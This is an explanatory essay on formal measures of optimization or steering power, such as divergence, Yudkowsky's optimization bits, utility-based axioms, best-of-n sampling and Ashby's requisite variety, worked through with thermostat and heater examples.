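# Measuring how much an AI system steers the world toward particular outcomes

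## What would a measure of steering have to measure?

A system steers the world when it makes some outcomes more likely, and others less likely, than they would be without it. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room. A language-model agent, a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a code editor, steers whatever those tools can affect. AI safety researchers often call this optimization. *Optimization*, an explanatory page from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Cybernetics, information theory, physics and AI safety all have formulas that might measure the strength of this effect.

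According to *Defining optimization*, a companion page, the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their environment strongly. If so, the claim that one system is more dangerous than another is partly a claim about how strongly each can optimize, a quantity that has no unit yet. Limits on AI also need a defined quantity to apply to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, and to require safeguards before each step up.

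Most of the formal work starts from the hope that optimization might be quantified in the way information was. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) recalls that "information" was a vague word before Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which let people quantify it in bits across very different settings.

*Defining optimization* states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, and the existing proposals define it in different ways. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) computes how improbable a result as good as the observed one would have been without optimization. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies under Flint's definition, though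 only weakly. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system qualify more strongly, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that gravity alone could not move it past.

Even the term "optimization power" has more than one meaning. Yudkowsky uses it for a total number of bits, while Dovetail uses it for a rate, optimization per unit time. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proposes another definition, treating an optimizer as a rule that takes a power k, a goal and an initial distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change, and as k grows without limit, probability concentrates on the states that score highest. These conditions would still hold if every k were doubled, so they describe the effect of more power but don't fix a unit for measuring it in a real system.

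### Four quantities from information theory

Most of the candidate measures use the bit, a unit from information theory. For example, a room's temperature might be equally likely to fall in any of eight five-degree bands, from 0 to 40 °C, if nothing controls it. The eight bands are the outcome space, the set of end results that a measure distinguishes. The equal probabilities are the default distribution, the probabilities of those results when the system being studied does nothing or is absent.

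Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, one bit for every halving of the possibilities. To learn that the room is at 20–25 °C is to learn something of probability 1/8, which is worth 3 bits. **Entropy** is the average of this over all outcomes, and so a measure of how uncertain one is beforehand:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The room's entropy is 3 bits, and uneven probabilities would lower it. In *A visual introduction to information theory*, Pinkard and Waller (2022) give the example of a marble that is blue with probability 1/2, gray with probability 1/4, and yellow or green with probability 1/8 each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely colours. Pinkard and Waller also stress that only the probabilities of events count in the theory, not what the events are or mean, which matters a good deal for steering.

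**Mutual information** is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose the room's thermostat has a dial with eight settings, one per band, and the occupant chooses among them at random with equal probability. If the thermostat always brings the room to the chosen band, knowing the setting leaves no uncertainty about the temperature band, and the mutual information between the two is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the dial is worn, so that neighbouring settings work as pairs and either setting in a pair is equally likely to produce either of that pair's two bands, one bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information drops to 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

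These figures depend on how the occupant uses the dial. If nobody ever touches it the temperature never varies, its entropy is zero, and so is the mutual information, although the thermostat works perfectly. **Channel capacity** removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

The capacity is 3 bits for the good dial and 2 bits for the worn one, whether or not anybody turns it.

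The last quantity is **divergence** (in full, Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy), which measures how far a distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical. Let Q be a room's default temperature distribution, with probability 1/8 for each of eight bands, and let P be the distribution under a thermostat that always holds 20–25 °C. Seven of the eight terms in the divergence are zero because P gives those bands no probability, and the remaining one is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. If the thermostat holds its band only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise lands in any of the other seven with equal probability, the divergence is about 2.25 bits.

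The order of the two distributions matters, because divergence is infinite if the second gives zero probability to something the first allows (*Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities*, 2015). If P and Q were exchanged, the perfect thermostat would score infinity, and so would any device that ruled out even one band the default allows. Mutual information is also a divergence, between the actual joint behaviour of two quantities and the behaviour they would show if they were independent (*An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, 2011), so it too compares what happens with a baseline.

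### Three choices behind every number

The thermostat scores 3 bits. Unlike the thermostat's weight, this score depends on decisions made by whoever does the measuring.

The outcome space is one of them. If the measurer halves each band, making sixteen, a thermostat steady enough to stay within one half-band scores 4 bits. If the measurer instead cuts each original band into 1,024 slices, a thermostat that stays within one slice scores 13. If the only outcomes are "below 20" and "20 and above", the thermostat scores 1. The extra bits from finer slices reflect real precision, and they stop increasing once the slices are finer than the thermostat's control. A thermostat that drifts evenly over its whole five-degree band scores 3 bits however thin the slices are, because divergence compares two probabilities that shrink together. (Entropy, as Pinkard and Waller explain, grows without limit as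 the slices get finer, because it takes more bits to describe where a continuous quantity lies.) But the measurer also decides which variables to include. If the thermostat keeps an indicator lamp lit that would otherwise have been on or off with equal probability, independently of the temperature, counting the lamp adds a bit, and the formula doesn't determine whether to count it.

The default distribution makes as much difference. In a mild climate, where the room would have been at 20–25 °C half the time anyway, the same thermostat scores only 1 bit. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet to Earth. The default distribution could cover every place the samples might end up in a volume of space containing both planets. It could instead cover only the outcomes consistent with the fuel releasing a certain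 amount of energy, or only the orbits of that energy that pass through the launch site. Assuming more about the system in advance makes the rocket's arrival less surprising, so it scores fewer bits.

One way to define the default is to compare the system with a reference agent that takes a "null action" and lets the environment run its course, which *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes. This helps only if doing nothing has a clear meaning. For the thermostat, it might mean that the heater is off, that the heater is stuck on, or that a person gets up and opens a window.

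A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To assign the taco its default probability in each place, one must already know what makes the task easy or hard there, which is close to what one set out to measure. The commenter seems right that finding the default is the hard part, but how much this undermines a measure depends on the measure. If the measurer has ranked the outcomes from worst to best, changing the default changes the number of bits but never puts a worse result above a better one. Under plain divergence, changing the default can reverse the order. If two thermostats hold different temperature bands, the one whose band was rarer by default scores higher, and a change of climate can change which band that is.

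The divergence does not depend on the goal. Suppose the thermostat holds the room at 35–40 °C, which is dangerous for anyone living in it. The divergence is still 3 bits, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. Distinguishing a comfortable room from a dangerous one requires specifying a goal, for instance by ranking the bands, as Yudkowsky's measure requires. The best band then scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

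A measure can leave out the goal deliberately. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that can only give advice, defines the adviser's power as how far it could move events from the person's default course, and argues that this is right to include destructive capacity. If the purpose is to assess how much of a threat a system poses, a thermostat that can heat a room enough to kill the occupant should not score zero just because that outcome ranks last under its goal.

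A measure that doesn't refer to a goal counts passive constraints as steering. A bottle cap confines the water to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise reach, which produces a large divergence, yet few people would call a bottle cap an optimizer. If the measure does refer to a goal, the measurer might choose that goal after seeing the result, and any sequence of events perfectly achieves the goal of producing exactly that sequence. *Defining optimization* lists both as difficult cases. The second is easier to guard against, because the measurer can fix the goal before looking at the result or require an inferred goal to predict something new.

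### Two distinctions

The first distinction is between the influence a system exerts and the influence it could have. If the occupant of the room with the working thermostat leaves the dial at 20–25 °C all year, the divergence from the default is 3 bits, the mutual information between dial and temperature is zero, and the capacity of the dial is 3 bits. All three figures are correct, because divergence measures the thermostat's effect on the room, mutual information measures the effect of turning the dial, and capacity measures the effect that turning it could have. A log of past temperatures is enough to estimate the exerted influence, but not the capacity of a dial that nobody has turned. Estimating that capacity requires either trying the settings or having a trustworthy model of what they would do. Empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its future states, also measures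 what a system could do, as does Oberman's measure of the adviser's power, which takes the largest deviation over everything the adviser might say.

The other distinction is between having influence and getting what one aims at. Suppose an electrician has crossed the wires, so that every setting reliably produces a band other than the one on its label, and no two settings produce the same band. Mutual information and capacity are unchanged. An occupant who trusts the labels gets the wrong temperature every time, while one who has worked out the crossing can get any temperature they want. Someone can also get the desired temperature without any influence over it, if the room is always comfortable. Oberman requires any admissible measure of power to track steering rather than this kind of luck.

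These distinctions affect whether it is reasonable to want a single number. Oberman starts from an ordering without numbers: one position is at least as powerful as another if, for every possible goal, the best result available from it is at least as good. This ordering cannot rank some pairs. For example, a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks. Ranking one above the other requires another input, such as a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome. Measures that respect the ordering agree on every pair it ranks and can differ only on the rest. This suggests that a number for what a system could do will depend partly on the system and partly on a decision about which abilities to weigh more heavily. Oberman's result doesn't guarantee the same agreement among measures of the influence a system actually exerts.

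The main families of measures quantify different things. Optimization power, in Yudkowsky's sense, measures how improbable it would have been by default to get a result at least as good as the one achieved. Requisite variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is how many different responses a controller needs to hold an outcome steady against a given range of disturbances. Information-theoretic limits on control set how much a controller can gain from observing the thing it controls. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions could have on its future. Causal path entropy measures how widely the paths a system might follow from its present state spread out. Attainment power combines the chances that an agent would reach each goal on a list if it pursued that goal. Goal-directedness measures how well the pursuit of some goal explains or predicts what a system does.

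## How many bits of optimization does an outcome represent?

Given a ranking of the outcomes, called a preference ordering, and a default distribution, Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome x as

OP(x) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default and a system brings about the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability of doing at least that well by default is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a logarithm because skilled work produces results that would be very unlikely by default. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

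For an action that could lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages their scores. Scores add up over unrelated tasks. If a system's result falls in the top quarter on one task and the top eighth on another, the default probability of doing at least that well on both is 1/32, so the system scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The same chess program therefore scores a hundred times as much for winning a hundred equally hard games as for winning one.

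The score also measures how surprising the result should be to someone who believed that nothing was optimizing. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though its default probability is only 1 in 1,024. The strength of the evidence depends on what an optimizer would have produced, which the score doesn't measure.

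### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by it, so nothing would count as an optimizer to them. Another replied that surprise is measured as if there were no optimizer, whatever the measurer actually believes. This means the measurer sets aside what they know about the system and keeps the rest of their knowledge.

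The meaning of "no optimizer" is even less clear for some systems than for a thermostat. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, found it easier to imagine the world without an AI program in a box than without evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing the system's output with random noise. If an AI affects the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, the default would give equal probability to each of the 2^1,000,000,000 signals it could send in a second. The advantage is that this separates skill from physical power, so paralysed people don't score lower just because they can't raise an arm. Altair replied that random output is not neutral, because random signals make a car jerk around and hit things, while a car with no controller stays still. A controller measured against a random default would therefore earn bits for leaving the car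 parked.

Padding the outcome space can also inflate the score. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest number possible, and it prints 0. If it can print any number of up to ten digits, all equally likely by default, the score is 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, the same trivial solution scores 66 bits.

Some easy tasks score as high as hard ones, or higher. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), another post by Yudkowsky, compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. The first is to output a string in which no two consecutive bits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits,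 although a few lines of code can achieve it. The second is to output an MP3 file of a pleasant song. This is much harder, but success scores lower because far more strings qualify.

Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy because a person quickly thinks of a short program that prints it. A searcher that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed would find the alternating string harder to produce than the song. He distinguished optimization power from how impressive a solution is to humans, which depends on how humans search. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue count only once the effort of writing it, but the machine has to search for good moves in every game. Another commenter answered that the alternating string would again be much easier than the song if the tester graded each attempt instead of only passing or failing it.

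So the bits measure how hard an outcome is to reach by blind search. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion thread, compares subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of choosing values that make a logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. They then get the same score, even though subtraction is easy and no efficient general method is known for satisfiability. This is a serious problem if the score is meant to measure intelligence. It is less serious if the score is meant to measure effect on the world, because someone who brings about the best possible world by pressing a button has still steered it a long way.

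Resource limits raise a similar issue. A critic in the 2012 thread pointed out that the definition doesn't include limits on time or memory, so a program that tries every possibility gets the highest possible score. Another participant replied that the score depends on the outcome achieved. An AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if it spends the year on an exhaustive search. The critic largely accepted this, and the participant granted that the score belongs to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. A foolish king can therefore outscore a brilliant peasant, and a score obtained on one set of computers is weak evidence of how the same software would score on a larger one.

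Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as bits of optimization divided by resources used. After the economist Robin Hanson objected, Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* that the division was "handwaving". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both have the same ratio, but they may not be equally well designed, and an 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one. He was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which the system that does better with the same resources ranks higher.

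### How much better is better?

The remaining objection is that an ordering doesn't show how large an improvement is. Of eight equally likely outcomes with utilities 0 to 7, the best scores 3 bits, and it would still score 3 bits if its utility were ten trillion. Altair's later draft, *Introduction to optimization*, accepts this limitation. His formalism ranks states as better or worse than one another but gives no meaning to how bad a state is.

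The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* argues that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply was that the bit count is correct, but the problem leaves little to gain. If solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then one bit of optimization is enough to get at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

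The reply works only for outcomes that are certain, because, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out, an ordering alone cannot rank systems that produce different mixtures of outcomes. Averaging Yudkowsky's bits does rank them, but the ranking sometimes disagrees with the ranking by average utility. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A system that always delivers the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A system that delivers the worst outcome half the time and the best outcome half the time scores 0.79 bits on average, though its average utility is 2 and the first system's is 3.

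Using the utilities themselves could remedy this, but standard utility functions have no natural unit or zero. They come from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about choices between gambles, and multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change those choices. A measure that changes under either operation depends on an arbitrary convention, just as the ratio of two temperatures depends on whether they are in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

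In 2012 Altair tried to base a measure on the rate at which expected utility rises. He wanted its sign to match the direction of change, and he wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, as when a system improves itself. His tentative answer, which he found ad hoc, was to divide the rate of change by the absolute value of expected utility. If a system raises expected utility from 1.5 to 2, the score is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Adding 100 to every utility reduces the score to about 0.005. Altair suggested that optimizers might have a natural zero, the point at which they have no resources and can do nothing. Standard utility theory has no such zero, and it is hard to see how anyone measuring a system would locate it.

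He later went back to orderings. *The optimization toolbox* (2023), another of his drafts, takes the change in a system's score between two times and subtracts the average change over a set of possible starting conditions. The subtraction is meant to exclude movement up the ordering that would happen anyway. If an untouched cup of coffee gains 3 bits on a scale of coolness in ten minutes, and a cup in a refrigerator gains 5, the refrigerator's contribution is 2 bits.

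*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried a different modification. For the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, it used their share of default expected utility instead of their share of default probability, measuring each utility from the worst outcome. Rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change this score, but the score depends on a worst outcome that may never occur. With four equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 1, 2 and 3, achieving 2 scores log₂(6/5), or 0.26 bits. Adding a catastrophe of utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the score to almost exactly 1 bit, which is what Yudkowsky's formula gives. As the catastrophe gets worse, the differences among the other utilities matter less and the score approaches Yudkowsky's, rather than becoming arbitrarily low as the post says it can. Also, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the sum, the second best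 of three outcomes always scores zero, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) approaches the problem through data compression. An efficient code gives more probable states shorter descriptions, and the ideal length for a state x with probability m(x) is log₂(1/m(x)) bits. Wentworth lets m describe the world as someone would like it to be, rather than as they believe it is. If m gives a finished house a high probability and a pile of lumber a low one, building the house from the lumber shortens the description of the world.

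Any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes yields such a model. In base 2, one version is

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes

so that the description length of x is log₂ Z − u(x). Each extra unit of expected utility shortens the expected description by one bit, and whatever maximizes the one minimizes the other.

With utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and the four description lengths are 3.91, 2.91, 1.91 and 0.91 bits. If the outcomes are equally likely by default, the average length is 2.41 bits. A system that always delivers utility 2 reduces it to 1.91, a saving of 0.5 bits. Doubling the utilities to 0, 2, 4 and 6 leaves the preferences, the system and the world unchanged, but Z becomes 85 and the average now falls from 3.41 bits to 2.41, a saving of 1 bit. Wentworth notes that each utility function corresponds to a whole family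 of models, one for each choice of scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, but that the number of bits gained is just the number of units of utility gained.

The equivalence does provide a way to interpret a goal. The average description length is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus their divergence from m. In the first version of the example, the entropy is 2 bits and the divergence is 0.41 bits by default, while under the system they are 0 and 1.91 bits. The system moves the world further from the desired model but still reduces the average description length, from 2.41 to 1.91 bits, because it removes all the uncertainty. If the entropy cannot change, only the divergence can fall, so maximizing utility amounts to making the world resemble m. Wentworth shows that one can put any such problem into this form by adding variables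 that m ignores.

Wentworth's readers also discussed the more general idea that optimizing means shrinking the set of possible states. One of them described a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and ten heavy rocks that one person wants in the bottom row and another wants in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable and every arrangement is equally likely, each goal is worth about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes more energy. Wentworth answered that energy matters because it could have served other goals, so the outcome space should include the places where one might otherwise have used it. The reader was not persuaded, and replied that turning one huge die to a chosen face might take as much energy as turning a thousand small ones, but shrink the state space far less. Wentworth's answer seems right in principle, but it makes the outcome space much larger, and anyone measuring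 optimization this way would need to know the value of energy everywhere else.

### Six requirements for a measure

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, followed it later in 2023 with a list of what a measure based on utilities ought to satisfy. Let p be the default distribution, q the distribution that the system's action produces, and u the utility function. Their six formal requirements for a score OP(p, q, u) are:

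1. Small changes in p, q or u produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying u by a positive constant changes nothing.
3. Adding a constant to u changes nothing.
4. The score is zero if expected utility under q is the same as under p.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
6. The score of a mixture of two distributions is the corresponding mixture of their scores.

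A seventh, informal criterion is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should offer something that expected utility doesn't, and it should not be affected by things like an imaginary catastrophe.

They proved that the first six leave only expected utility on a different scale. The sixth means that the score is an average, under q, of some number attached to each outcome. Those numbers are themselves a utility function. By the fifth requirement they rank all gambles exactly as u does, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then says that they must equal u multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The fourth fixes the added constant, so that

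OP(p, q, u) = c × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

where the positive factor c may depend on p and u but not on q. For instance, c could be 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. A system that raises expected utility from 1.5 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 would then score 0.5/3, or one sixth.

The six requirements are consistent with each other, although people sometimes call this an impossibility result. They make it unlikely that a measure can also meet the seventh. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left open that some subtle choice of c might still be interesting, but regarded the proof as moderately strong evidence against it. For a fixed default and goal, the factor c can't affect comparisons between actions, because every measure that meets the six requirements ranks actions by expected utility.

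One can also question the requirements. Someone who wants as much income as possible might earn more from a menial job than from an armed robbery they get away with. Under the fifth requirement, taking the job counts as more optimization, though the robbery is harder to pull off. A defender could reply that only useful optimization should count. But usefulness and difficulty are different quantities, and someone worried about what an AI system is capable of may well care more about the robbery. Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth requirements, and the last two failures result partly from its design, which never uses the utilities.

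Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the sixth requirement. He starts with a measure of disturbance that doesn't depend on goals, such as divergence. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance of the default that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the system's. If the system changed a great deal but a slight change would have done as well, only the slight change counts. If the system lowers expected utility, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to get back to an expected utility as high as the default's. This measure meets the first five requirements, but single outcomes no longer have scores that can be averaged. It therefore has a counterpart to the entropy of a distribution but none to the information in one event.

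### One system, three scores

Suppose that four outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. A system delivers utility 2 for certain. The divergence of its distribution from the default is

1 × log₂ (1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits

Two of the four outcomes are at least as good as the one delivered, so Yudkowsky's score is

−log₂ (2/4) = 1 bit

For Garrabrant's score, one needs the distribution closest to the default among those with an expected utility of at least 2. The default's is 1.5. A standard result says that the closest distribution multiplies the default probability by the same factor r for each extra unit of utility, which makes the four probabilities proportional to 1, r, r² and r³. Expected utility is then 2 if

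(r + 2r² + 3r³) / (1 + r + r² + r³) = 2

which simplifies to r³ = r + 2, so r is about 1.52. The probabilities are 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42, and their divergence from the default is

−0.127 − 0.083 + 0.041 + 0.317 ≈ 0.15 bits

The published formula puts the default distribution first in the divergence. That order also gives 0.15 bits here, but it gives an infinite score to a system that always delivers the best outcome. The order used above gives that system 2 bits.

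The table compares this system with four other cases, counting only gains in Garrabrant's column and averaging Yudkowsky's score where the outcome varies.

| What happens | Divergence (bits) | Yudkowsky (bits) | Garrabrant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, unchanged | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Utility 2 for certain | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Utility 1 or 3, equally likely | 1 | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| Utility 3 for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
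| Utility 0 for certain | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Divergence is high when the outcome is predictable, whichever outcome it is. Yudkowsky's score is high when the outcome ranks high. A system that does nothing still scores 0.85 bits on average, because outcomes better than the worst one occur by chance, so an average score means little until the default's average is subtracted. Garrabrant's score measures the rise in expected utility by the fewest bits that could have produced that rise.

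The low score of 0.15 bits comes from comparing a certain utility of 2 with a gamble that ends in the worst outcome 12 per cent of the time. Anyone who would much prefer the certain outcome will find this comparison unfair. Formally, the utilities should already reflect that preference, but then the score is only as accurate as the utility function, and nobody has one for real systems.

### Best of n

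Language models are one setting where the default distribution is not in dispute. The model assigns an explicit probability to every text it could produce, so its unmodified version, usually called the base model, can serve as the default. A simple way to improve on the base model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from it, scores them with a reward function, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

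To find the divergence this creates, replace each output by its percentile t in the base model's own ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has probability density n·tⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Its divergence from the uniform distribution is

∫ n·tⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·tⁿ⁻¹) dt = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. For n = 1,000 it is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. Once n is large, each doubling adds about one bit, so the number of samples rises exponentially with the divergence.

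Researchers used this formula as an exact value before others proved that it is in general an upper bound. It is exact when the percentiles form a continuum, and nearly exact when no single output has much probability. Suppose the base model has only two possible outputs, one better than the other, each with probability 1/2. Choosing the better of two draws gives the better output with probability 3/4, a divergence of 0.19 bits, but the formula gives 0.28. If the base model always gives the same answer, the true divergence is zero for every n, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. Treating the formula as exact therefore overstates how far selection has moved a model that almost always gives the same answer.

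Yudkowsky's measure gives different figures for the same procedure. On a continuous ranking, its average score for the best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats, which is 4.88 bits for n = 16 and 1.44 bits for n = 1, where there is no selection.

The divergence formula depends only on n, so it gives the same value whether the reward function picks the most accurate answer, the most flattering one or the worst. It also measures change in the model's outputs, not in the world. A model that chooses among sixteen versions of a poem may diverge from its default by 2.65 bits and affect almost nothing. If a language-model agent approves a bank transfer half the time by default, making it always approve is a divergence of 1 bit, whatever the size of the transfer.

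## How many different responses does a controller need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets the minimum number of different responses a controller needs to hold an outcome steady, whereas optimization power and divergence both score results. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states or responses, or the logarithm of that number.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby presents the problem as a game. Player D chooses a disturbance, which is a row of a table. Player R sees that choice and picks a response, which is a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column cross. Ashby's first table has three disturbances and three responses, and every row contains each of the outcomes a, b and c once, so R can force any of the three.

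### The counting version

R has less control when there are more disturbances than responses. Suppose the weather alone could leave a room in any of eight temperature bands, each 5 °C wide, and a heater can raise the temperature by 0, 5, 10 or 15 °C. In the table below, the rows are kinds of weather, the columns are heater settings, and the entries are the resulting temperatures.

| Unheated room (°C) | Heater off | +5 | +10 | +15 |
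|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | **15–20** |
| 5–10 | 5–10 | 10–15 | **15–20** | 20–25 |
| 10–15 | 10–15 | **15–20** | 20–25 | 25–30 |
| 15–20 | **15–20** | 20–25 | 25–30 | 30–35 |
| 20–25 | 20–25 | 25–30 | 30–35 | **35–40** |
| 25–30 | 25–30 | 30–35 | **35–40** | 40–45 |
| 30–35 | 30–35 | **35–40** | 40–45 | 45–50 |
| 35–40 | **35–40** | 40–45 | 45–50 | 50–55 |

The bold entries show a strategy that leaves only two outcomes, 15–20 °C in the four coldest kinds of weather and 35–40 °C in the four warmest. No strategy can leave just one outcome. At any one setting, each kind of weather produces a different temperature band, so no band appears twice in a column. With four columns, a band can appear in at most four of the eight rows, so covering all eight rows takes at least two bands.

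The counting version of the law needs exactly this condition: under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. The number of outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If V stands for the logarithm of each number,

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

which for the heater is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The proof depends only on how the entries in a table can be arranged, so no new machine could overturn it. Ashby compared the law to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

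A controller may not be able to reach the minimum with a particular table. One of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, so at least three outcomes must remain. The best strategy for it leaves five, partly because two of the disturbances lead only to outcomes that no other disturbance can produce.

The condition often doesn't hold, and the controller then needs fewer responses, because the environment absorbs some disturbances by itself. In another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, one response produces outcome a against four of the disturbances, so R can force a every time with only two responses. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ k. For example, if better insulation narrows the unheated range to the four bands from 5 to 25 °C, with two kinds of weather leading to each, then k is 2 and the minimum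 is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 bits, so the heater can hold the room at 20–25 °C in all weathers. Ashby's examples are a tortoise, whose shell blocks many different blows without any response, and a fencer without armour, who has to parry each one.

### The entropy version

The counting version treats rare and common disturbances alike. To take probabilities into account, let D, R and E be the disturbance, the response and the outcome. The condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that someone who knows the response is at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. Knowing the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R), and therefore

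H(E) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

The controller can remove at most I(D;R) bits of uncertainty, which is the information its responses share with the disturbances. Since I(D;R) is never larger than H(R), the bound H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) also holds, and this form is closest to the counting version. If the environment absorbs K bits by itself, the minimum H(E) falls by K bits.

Suppose the four coldest kinds of weather split a probability of 90 per cent equally, and the four warmest split the remaining 10 per cent equally. The entropy of the weather is then 2.47 bits. Under the strategy in the table, the heater uses each setting a quarter of the time, so its responses have an entropy of 2 bits. The room's temperature has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the smallest amount the law allows. The counting version still gives 1 bit, because it counts the hot room as one outcome regardless of how rare it is.

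If someone turned the dial at random without checking the weather, I(D;R) would be zero, and the temperature would be at least as uncertain as the weather. Adding more settings would not help, because a large repertoire helps only if the controller matches its responses to the disturbances. Touchette and Lloyd later made this point precise with a bound on how much a controller gains from observation.

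### What the law measures

The law gives a necessary condition for control, which depends on the chosen sets of disturbances and acceptable outcomes. Suppose any temperature from 15 to 25 °C is acceptable. Two bands are then acceptable, so eight kinds of weather require at least four responses. The heater has four, but it succeeds in only five kinds of weather because it can't cool the room. An air conditioner with the same variety, 2 bits, succeeds in all eight if its four settings warm the room by 5 or 15 °C or cool it by 5 or 15 °C.

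A strategy that leaves few outcomes can also leave bad ones. The strategy in bold leaves as few outcomes as possible, but it makes the room dangerously hot in half the kinds of weather.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes control as preventing variety from passing from the environment to the system. Ashby illustrates this with two water baths, the better of which has a temperature record that gives no information about the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it. Good control therefore means low mutual information between disturbances and temperature, whereas for the thermostat dial, a high value was a sign of control. A perfect thermostat has zero mutual information between the weather and the temperature it controls, which is why its dial can share 3 bits with that temperature. Ashby says that perfect regulation against disturbances gives complete control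 to whoever sets the target.

Ashby also applied the law to politics, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany, though commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". The law limits how many separate things one person can regulate. It doesn't measure the importance of a single decision, such as an order to start a war.

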